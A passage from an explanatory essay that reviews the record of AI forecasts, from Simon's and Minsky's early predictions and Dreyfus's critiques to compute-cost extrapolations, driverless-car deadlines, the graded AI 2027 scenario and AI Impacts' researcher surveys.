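Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that all such forecasts are flawed because a machine that works differently from a brain may need a very different amount of computing power. The errors so far support his criticism of the method, since the forecasts were most wrong about efficiency. But they don't show that forecasting from computing power is useless, because increasing the computing power used in training did bring the abilities that Cotra and Moravec expected. The 2043 forecast by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also relies on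 a comparison with the brain, but its estimate of the brain's computing power is much higher, which implies that AI will need more.

### Forecasts that costs would stop progress

In May 2018, *AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, found that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012 (OpenAI later corrected this to 3.4), a 300,000-fold increase. Several researchers replied that nobody could pay for such growth for long.

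Ryan Carey calculated the cost of this growth in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, which the research project AI Impacts published that July. The largest training runs were growing far faster than chips were getting cheaper, so their cost was rising tenfold every year or so. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most another three and a half to ten years, depending on how much a company or government would spend and how fast computing got cheaper.

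He was right, and the trend ended even sooner than his argument required. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program at the top of OpenAI's chart, used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2017. At the old rate, the largest training run would have used about 550 times as much by May 2020, when GPT-3 appeared. GPT-3 used only twice as much. In 2025, Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but continuing the old trend would have taken more than 50,000 times that amount.

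Carey forecast that growth in computing power would slow, and he didn't claim that AI would then stop improving. Growth did slow, but it was still very fast. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about 1,600-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or 4.4-fold a year.

Neil Thompson and three colleagues concluded in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) that progress along existing lines was quickly becoming unsustainable economically, technically and environmentally. They collected results from more than 1,000 papers on tasks such as recognising images and translating text, and measured how much extra computing each improvement had taken.

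Thompson and his colleagues' best-known example is ImageNet, a test in which a program names the main object in a photograph. The best systems then made errors on about 11.5% of the pictures. In a 2021 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, they calculated that the error rate would fall to 5% by 2025 if the trend continued, but that training such a system would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month.

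Nobody spent the $100 billion, and the best published error rate was still about 9% in 2023, so the forecast held up on that narrow point. But ImageNet became a poor measure of progress. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels in its test set are wrong, so a system that recognised every object correctly would still miss the 5% target. Developers also moved on to general models that can describe a picture, answer questions about it and write software, none of which could be predicted from the ImageNet curve.

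The wider warning did not come true because companies spent more and became more efficient. They went from spending a few million dollars on a training run to hundreds of millions, because they could sell the result. They also found ways to get more from each operation, which Thompson and his colleagues had named as the way to avoid the problem. Their forecast depended on methods staying much the same, but methods changed.

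Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser revisited OpenAI's trend in a January 2022 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *AI and Compute: How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* They gave three reasons to expect a slowdown: training was becoming too expensive, there were too few AI chips, and it was hard to make very large numbers of chips work together. They thought the trend could last a few more years at most and might already have ended. They advised governments to put more effort into talent and efficient methods, and less into computing power alone.

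Lohn and Musser were right about the 3.4-month doubling, which had ended before they wrote, but less right about what should replace it. Ten months after their paper, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the demand that followed paid for far larger training runs and chip orders than most people had thought likely. Chip supply and the difficulty of connecting chips limited growth to around 4.4-fold a year but did not stop it. Efficient methods mattered as much as Lohn and Musser expected, but they accompanied growth in computing rather than replacing it.

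The arithmetic behind these warnings is still sound, but it now gives a later date. If the computing used in the largest training runs keeps growing 4.4-fold a year and computing per dollar improves by 40% a year, the cost of a run triples every year. Starting from $500 million in 2025, it would reach 1% of American output in about six years. Growth in training runs will have to slow by then unless AI has made the economy much larger. A limit on the size of new runs would limit how fast AI gains abilities, but it would not raise the cost of running existing models.

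## Well-known predictions that AI was close or out of reach

The forecasters in the previous section mostly extrapolated prices or computing power. Others looked at what AI could do and judged how long the rest would take, or whether machines would ever manage it. In November 1957, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a lecture he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. It contained four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes in full.

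| Prediction for 1967 | What happened | Years late |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997 | 30 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had posed in the 1930s | 29 |
| Critics will accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | In the 1990s some listeners took a program's pieces for works by Bach | About 30 |
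| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Has not happened | 59 so far |

These scores are generous, because Kasparov kept his title after the match, the program proved someone else's conjecture rather than discovering one itself, and the listeners were not critics.

A computer scientist later asked Simon about the chess prediction in an email exchange titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). Simon still called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He was right that machines would play chess better than any person, but it took 40 years instead of ten. Anyone who had invested based on his date would have lost money.

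### General intelligence within twenty years

Luke Muehlhauser (2016), writing for Open Philanthropy, traced many early predictions to their original texts. The best known is Herbert Simon's claim that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Simon first published it in 1960. It was therefore due by 1980 or 1985 and is at least 41 years late.

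The rest of the passage is more relevant to the claim about cost. Simon expected comparative advantage to decide how work was divided between people and machines, even once machines could do everything. People would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving unfamiliar problems and serving customers face to face. Simon expected machines to become this capable far too soon, but his list is still a fair description of work people do.

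In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. Language models can now do a great many kinds of intellectual work, about 30 years after that deadline.

Unusually, the mathematician I. J. Good predicted a price as well as a date. In 1962 he guessed that a machine able to design better machines, and so set off an explosion in science, would arrive in 1978 and cost around $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. That is about $5 billion in today's money, ten times Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of training Grok 4. Good's cost estimate looks more sensible than his date. By 1970, he had moved the date to about 1994.

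In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying a computer after a five-minute text conversation. The computer would therefore have to fool the questioner at least 30% of the time, not 70% as the roboticist Rodney Brooks states. A chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy fooled 33% of judges in 2014, and GPT-4 fooled 54% in a more careful test in 2024. Turing's date was 14 to 24 years too early, depending on which test is used.

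### The quotation that Minsky denied

Darrach (1970), in a *Life* magazine article about a robot called Shakey, quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, that is, by 1978. This is the most extreme prediction attributed to Minsky, though he may not have made it.

Minsky denied having said it as soon as the article appeared, and later said that Darrach had made it up. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to doubt the article. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach also claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, though it could hardly get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that Darrach described seeing it in action even though the team had never demonstrated anything for him.

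Minsky's own account is also hard to confirm. He recalled agreeing at the time with his colleague John McCarthy, who expected an intelligent machine in "four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981. The 1970 quotation is too doubtful to count as a failed forecast, but the 1967 sentence, which Minsky published himself, shows that he was too optimistic.

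### Critics of the early promises

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate its AI work. According to Brey (2001), RAND published his report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, over Newell and Simon's objections. Dreyfus (1965) found that no program could play even amateur chess, two years before the chess prediction fell due. Newell and Simon's own program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. The researcher Gelernter had predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they were not.

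Dreyfus thought early successes in AI repeatedly led to large promises and then to unexpected difficulties. He explained this pattern by sorting intelligent activity into four kinds.

| Kind of activity | Examples | What Dreyfus thought digital computers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memory games, word-by-word dictionaries | Most of it |
| Simple formal systems | Draughts, basic logic, reading a typed page | Most of it |
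| Complex formal systems | Chess, Go, difficult proofs | A small part |
| Informal, everyday activity | Riddles, translation in context, recognising distorted patterns | None of it |

Dreyfus used chess to argue that digital computers could not tolerate ambiguity as human players do. A program that evaluates positions needs a definition of "danger", but whether a piece is in danger depends on the rest of the position, including which other pieces are in danger, so a complete definition is circular. A human player avoids the problem by making the idea only as precise as the move requires.

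Muehlhauser concludes that Dreyfus was largely correct about the AI methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus was also right about the schedule. For the short run, he advised that people and computers work together, with the computer serving as a translator's dictionary or calculating variations for a chess player. Both uses later became common.

Digital computers have since passed the limits Hubert Dreyfus set for them. In 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a chess program from MIT. The loss didn't contradict his report, which described the programs of 1965. His view that chess programs would reach a limit in principle was later contradicted by Deep Blue. Digital computers have also learned to translate in context and recognise distorted patterns.

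Muehlhauser suggests that when Dreyfus wrote "digital computer", he often meant one programmed with the methods of his day. Dreyfus gave this reading some support by approvingly quoting Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who imagined a machine whose individual parts had no simple, separate functions. That describes a neural network well. But Dreyfus also wrote that machines with such flexibility "could not be digital computers". Modern neural networks run on digital chips, so his statement, taken literally, ruled out the technology that eventually worked.

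*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Dreyfus among its five case studies and concludes from them that experts are generally overconfident. Shannon was an exception. In 1963 he wrote that simulating networks of nerve cells had a long-range future, but he didn't expect spectacular results within a decade or two. Such results came in 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin. Shannon also thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, and warned that forecasts based on past trends often turn out far too conservative.

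In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet McCarthy and another AI researcher that no program would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, then lost to a program called Deep Thought in 1989. In 1990 the optimist Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the steady improvement of chess programs and correctly predicted that one would beat the best human player by 2000.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and found that no part of the field had produced the major impact that researchers had promised. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows exponentially with the size of the problem. General methods that worked on toy problems therefore failed on real ones. He reported that chess programs had reached about the level of English county club players, and that even this level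 of play relied on knowledge people had built into them.

Scientists had written to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and one that exceeded human intelligence by 2000. He was right to doubt both dates, but he gave no date of his own for when general methods might succeed. His verdict on general methods held for 44 years, until 2017, when the program AlphaZero learned to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone and beat the strongest existing program at each.

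Like the ALPAC report in machine translation, his report also affected later research. The British government used it to justify ending support for AI research at all but two universities.

### Tasks that fell sooner than experts expected

More recent sceptics have often been wrong within a few years.

| Prediction | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut, 1997: a computer may need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 81 years or more |
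| Rémi Coulom, 2014: maybe ten years for Go | The same match | 8 years |
| Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, 2004: hard to imagine a program that copies a driver turning left across traffic | Google's test cars were driving in cities by 2010, and the public could ride without a driver in Phoenix in 2020 | No date given; overtaken in 6 to 16 years |
| Terence Tao, 2024: the FrontierMath problems will resist AI for several years at least | Epoch AI declared the hardest part saturated in September 2026 | More than a year |

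Soon after Deep Blue's victory, Hut, an astrophysicist who played Go, told the *New York Times* that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing Go program after a few months of practice. He was right, but he could infer very little from this about the next twenty years. Go has far more possible moves than chess, so Deep Blue's method of searching enormous numbers of positions could not simply be scaled up. AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge positions, so it needed to search far fewer positions.

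Coulom had written one of the best Go programs of 2014 and told *Wired* he didn't like making predictions, but even he expected the final step to take about five times as long as it did. His knowledge of the existing programs didn't help him much in predicting what a well-funded company would do with a new method.

In *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Levy and Murnane asked which jobs computers would take. They reasoned that a computer needs rules, and that nobody could write down all the rules a driver follows when turning left. The second claim may well be true, but engineers got round it by training systems on examples instead. Levy and Murnane's argument has done much better as a forecast about employment than about what computers could do, because people still do nearly all the world's driving.

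Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, was commenting on FrontierMath at its launch in November 2024, when the best models solved under 2% of the problems. Within six weeks OpenAI reported about 25% for an early version of o3, although Epoch AI measured only around 10% when it tested the released model. Epoch AI added a harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025, and the best score was about 5%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem no AI had solved.

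The results call for some caution because OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems, and Epoch AI's corrections addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Still, Tao's estimate of "several years at least" was for an easier set than Tier 4, and the actual time was less than two years.

### Radiologists and driverless cars

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The first deadline passed in 2021, and the second is November 2026.

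AI has become good at reading some kinds of scan. In a Swedish trial with 80,000 women, it cut the work of reading mammograms by 44% and found at least as many cancers. But Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was bad. In a 2025 article for *Works in Progress*, Deena Mousa reported that American hospitals were offering a record 1,208 training posts in radiology and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time interpreting images. They also advise other doctors, talk to patients and supervise scans. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

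Driverless cars have the worst record of missed deadlines. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 predictions that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, some as early as 2018, and by Brooks's reckoning none has come true, even late. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In late 2025 he was promising to double a fleet of about 30 in Austin, and paying passengers still rode with a human safety monitor.

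Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, got much further. It operated in five American cities in 2025, with an estimated 1,800 cars that August. The cars can request guidance from staff in a control centre, and Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. They sent so many requests for confirmation that the staff couldn't keep up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Human help adds to the cost of running driverless taxis, just as checking AI's work adds to the cost of using it in an office. Brooks therefore expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether the business makes money.

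### Brooks's dated scorecard

Brooks has built and sold robots for decades. On 1 January 2018, he published a long list of dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and spaceflight. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. He has promised to review them every year until 2050.

In the latest edition, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, Brooks (2026) settles seven more predictions and leaves 19 open. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo expected to reach ten cities in 2026 and would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong, so he has already marked the prediction as correct. He has also marked as correct his prediction that robots that help elderly people wash and get out of bed would not arrive before 2028.

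His predicted dates have been much more accurate than the executives'. He even found he had been slightly too optimistic overall, for example in thinking that electric cars could reach 30% of American sales in 2027. In 2018 he also expected a widely accepted "next big thing" in AI to emerge between 2023 and 2027. He had no idea what it would be, but large language models became that next big thing in 2023.

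In his clearest miss, Brooks was too pessimistic about driverless taxis. He expected no service that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere in part of a major city before 2032. By the end of 2024, eight years earlier, Waymo offered what looked and felt like such a service in San Francisco. Brooks does not count this as a full miss, because people help the cars remotely. That is a fair point about the technology, but it matters less to taxi drivers who have lost customers to Waymo.

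A "no earlier than" prediction is also easier to get right than a "by this date" prediction, since it stays right if the event never happens. The same is true of forecasts that rule something out for the coming year. Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, and expects no AGI in 2026 or 2027. Someone who predicts every year that AGI will not arrive in the next one will be wrong at most once. Such a record is good evidence against people who expected AGI right away, but weak evidence about whether it will arrive by 2040. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several people who expected it right away, including Musk, who had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025.

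### Code written by AI, and AI 2027

Some recent predictions that AI was close have missed by months rather than decades. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months (by September 2025 at the latest) and essentially all of it in twelve months.

That October, Amodei said that the prediction had come true inside Anthropic. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. If that is the right measure, Anthropic was still short of 90% at least eight months after the deadline, and Amodei had not limited his prediction to one AI company. He was still much closer than anyone who had expected the share to stay low. The share measures lines of code rather than labour saved, because engineers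 still decide what to build and review the results.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI taking over its own development during 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on a podcast that this timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing (AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026)). In 2021, Kokotajlo had predicted what AI would be like in 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that he got most of it right. His misses included expecting AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and America to restrict chip exports to China in 2024. Both happened in 2022.

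The authors graded their scenario's first year themselves, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
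| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

They estimate that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Because seven of the 15 measurable predictions concern computing power, they averaged within categories first. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%. For time horizons, progress was either slightly ahead of the forecast or at 66% of its pace, because the graph they published in 2025 contained an error. Faulty checks may explain part of the shortfall on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed, and The Decoder reports that at least 59% of those had checks that reject correct solutions.

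At 65% of the predicted pace, AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. AI Futures Project expects growth in computing and staff to slow, which would delay this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The forecasts for 2026 are already diverging in the same way as those for 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation in 2026. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's revenue near $70 billion in September, while Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

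*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a sceptical forecast, says that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. Whether that comes true may depend on what counts as "meaningfully", since Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026.

### Quick on tests, slow on jobs

In these cases, sceptics since the 1990s have tended to be wrong about single, well-defined tasks, while enthusiasts have tended to be wrong about general intelligence and whole occupations. Both errors occurred with driving. Levy and Murnane doubted that a computer could make a left turn, but cars were doing it within about six years. The executives concluded from this that driverless cars would soon be everywhere, but ten years later the cars operate in a few cities.

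A well-defined task usually has fixed rules and a clear score, so a developer can let a program practise millions of times and measure every improvement. A job also includes rare situations, customers, legal responsibility and work that nobody has written down. A reader commenting on a LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* objected to forecasting from coding tests because software engineering involves much more than completing separate tasks.

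The pattern has exceptions. Simon and Newell were 30 years too early about chess, even though it was a narrow task. The early enthusiasts missed nearly all their deadlines, whereas Kokotajlo and Amodei have missed theirs by much less. Sceptics have also been right about more than jobs, as Levy's bet and Shannon's view of neural networks show.

These cases can't show how often either side is right, because people remember predictions that failed spectacularly. Muehlhauser notes that most early AI papers contained no forecast at all, and that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. The cases do suggest placing little confidence in claims, even by experts, that AI will stay too expensive for a particular, easily scored task. Claims that people will keep doing most of an occupation for another ten years have a better record.

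### When a solved task stops counting as intelligence

AI researchers have long complained that people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence around 1970 as whatever machines haven't done yet. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) described how people see a computer do something that would require thought in a person, then dismiss it as superficial imitation. If they do this every time, no achievement can count against the view that machines will stay inferior.

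Chess is the usual example. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence. In 1989 Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to read the best books and write the best plays, and that such a computer was impossible. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, many people decided that chess was only calculation.

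They had a good reason to change their minds, because Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess. Many of the first AI researchers had shared Kasparov's assumption, thinking that a program that played great chess would reveal the core of human thought. Deep Blue showed that both sides were wrong about what chess requires. Lowering one's opinion of a test is reasonable if a machine passes it without the wider abilities it was supposed to measure, but evasive if the machine also has those abilities.

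The complaint matters less for the cost claim, since an employer who needs a document translated doesn't care whether translation counts as intelligence. Forecasts need to state the task, the standard and the date in advance, because otherwise enthusiasts can move the target too, by making it easier. In 2017 a self-driving car meant one that needed no human help, and Brooks points out that the term now covers taxis with remote staff. He eventually accepted the looser meaning for his own prediction about 50 cities, and still expects that prediction to hold.

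## Databases, surveys and forecasting tournaments

Researchers have studied what forecasters in general expected, not just the famous ones, by collecting predictions in databases, surveying large groups of experts and running tournaments in which every forecast is scored.

### Ninety-five predicted dates

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found the predictions by searching the literature. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range.

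Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, but 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. One explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem important but can't be proved wrong until late in their career. Another theory is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for this, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

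Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and their time horizons were about as long as those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala thought this suggested that newer predictions might contain the same errors. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a prediction can fail only once its date has passed. A 1980 forecast of AI in fifty years, for example, could not yet have failed in 2012, so the failures were bound to be mostly short-range forecasts.

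Such a database also can't reveal which predictions are too late, because until human-level AI exists, a predicted date can only be proved too early. All the dates that had passed by 2012 were wrong, but they would have been wrong whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or in 2300. Their failure is a reason to doubt people who are sure that AI is about to arrive, but it doesn't show that people who expect it in the distant future forecast any better.

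Armstrong and Sotala have a better argument for distrusting all of these dates. Experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, but someone who predicts when AI will match people gets no such practice. They also separate progress that comes from sustained work, which managers can often estimate fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea, which nobody knows how to schedule. For the cost claim, this means that the price of an existing ability, which falls through the steady work of many engineers, is easier to extrapolate than the date when AI will gain a new ability.

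### A misread column

The most damaging finding in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, discovered that this finding rested on a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. It did have a column for predictions that relied on "expert authority" rather than on, say, a model or a philosophical argument, and the paper treated the 62 predictions marked there as the experts' predictions.

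Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, therefore appeared in both groups. Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction. The false conclusion came from a misunderstanding about what his coding of the data meant.

Armstrong then counted the predictions again, this time by the predictor's actual occupation.

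| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. AGI researchers were the most optimistic, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. The cluster around twenty years remains after the correction but looks weaker. The window containing 36% of predictions widened from ten years in the original count to fifteen in the new one.

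The correction removes the evidence that experts know no more than other people about when AI will arrive. It doesn't show that experts know more, because nobody can tell which group's predictions are most accurate until AI arrives.

### Who ended up in the database

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, also found that 46 of the 65 predictions in an edited version of the database came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who collected the predictions worked for MIRI, which had close ties to the futurists and created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Contractors who knew more people in mainstream machine learning might have found quite different predictions.

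The search turned up only three predictions made between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. Muehlhauser thinks most researchers had learned from the failures of the 1960s and stopped predicting human-level AI in the near future. The saying that AI is always twenty years away therefore fits some groups and periods much better than others.

He also questions whether AI has gone through repeated waves of failed promises about general intelligence. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. One configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Investors lost money when the boom ended, but few researchers had promised them a machine as intelligent as a person. Counting the 1980s as a second failed prediction of human-level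 AI would make the record look worse than it is.

### What researchers expected in 1972

A 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI gives a better idea of ordinary opinion among researchers. The British AI pioneer Donald Michie later published the results, but AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that little is known about how the poll worked, or even whether Michie ran it himself. Sixty-three of the respondents said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence, and the LessWrong post *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* lists their answers.

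| Time until human-level AI | Respondents | Year due |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 1977 |
| 10 years | 1 | 1982 |
| 20 years | 16 | 1992 |
| 50 years | 20 | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 26 | After 2022 |

The median answer was 50 years, longer than in almost all the later surveys that Grace (2015) compared it with in *Michie and overoptimism*. MIRI's database contained only 11 other predictions from before 1980, and Armstrong and Sotala had counted the whole survey as a single prediction. The common belief that early predictions were optimistic therefore rests mostly on far fewer researchers than answered this survey. Grace adds that people who make public statements tend to be more optimistic than their colleagues.

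In 2015 almost three-quarters of the answers could still have come true. The 50-year date passed in 2022, so 37 of the 63 respondents chose a date that is now in the past, and few people would say that computers had reached adult human intelligence by then. But the choices were crude, and someone who expected it to take 60 years might well have picked 50. The typical researcher in 1972 was probably too optimistic, but by much less than Herbert Simon, who in 1960 had allowed twenty years.

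### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and its *FAQ* explains the method. The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because the definition includes cost, respondents are almost directly estimating how long human labour will stay cheaper than AI for at least one task. A respondent who expected highly capable but expensive AI would have to give a late date.

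In a separate question, respondents estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the years by which they gave each event a 50% chance, assuming nothing disrupts scientific progress.

| Survey | Every task | Years ahead | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
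| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The results of the 2024 survey came out only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), the researchers invited people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after the researchers removed people invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The responses also predate all the models of 2025 and 2026.

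In these surveys, the predicted date of human-level AI moved 19 years closer between 2016 and 2024. If AI were always twenty years away, the date would have moved a year later each year. Before 2016, the expected wait had changed little. The median respondent expected human-level AI within 50 years when surveyed in 1972 and within 45 years in 2016, although the two surveys defined it differently.

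The estimates for every task moved earlier in each new survey. If researchers had been taking full account of the evidence, their revisions should have been about as likely to move later as earlier. Three revisions in the same direction suggest they may have been slow to react, but three is a small number and each survey had different respondents.

### Tasks and occupations

An occupation is made up of tasks, so AI that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in the 2024 survey the forecast dates for the two are 56 years apart. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but two similar groups of researchers gave very different answers to what should be nearly the same question. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why.

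AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a 2024 reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski, combines the answers to the 2023 survey's two questions, one about tasks and one about occupations. The combined forecast has a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Adamczewski also found that people cite the earlier date for tasks far more often than the later one for occupations. Quoting only 2042 as the researchers' forecast leaves out their answers about occupations.

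*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such wording effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. It also warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

Even with these problems, the surveys are hard to reconcile with the 0.4% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave for 2043. The median answer in the 2024 survey was a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2042. Part of the difference comes from the survey's assumption that nothing disrupts science. Removing Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's steps for regulation, war and other disruptions would raise their 0.4% to about 1%, which still leaves a fiftyfold gap. The survey also covers only whether such machines are possible, not whether enough of them have been built. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap.

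### How the 2016 milestones turned out

The surveys also include forecasts of when AI will reach specific milestones, and some of the forecast dates have passed. In 2016, researchers expected that AI would be able to write a high-school essay worthy of a good grade by about 2026, but ChatGPT could do it by the end of 2022. They also expected that robots would be able to fold laundry as well and as quickly as a shop assistant by about 2022, but robots could not do it by then.

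These two examples are typical. AI Impacts' March 2023 review, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, concludes that writing and coding had progressed faster than the researchers expected, while game playing and robotics had progressed more slowly. The slow progress in robotics matches Foxconn's experience.

The reviewer scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. To test whether the researchers at least knew which milestones would come first, the reviewer randomly shuffled their predicted dates among the milestones. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, worse than the real ones. The reviewer took this as slight evidence that researchers can tell which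 parts of AI will advance fastest.

### Forecasters who predicted test scores

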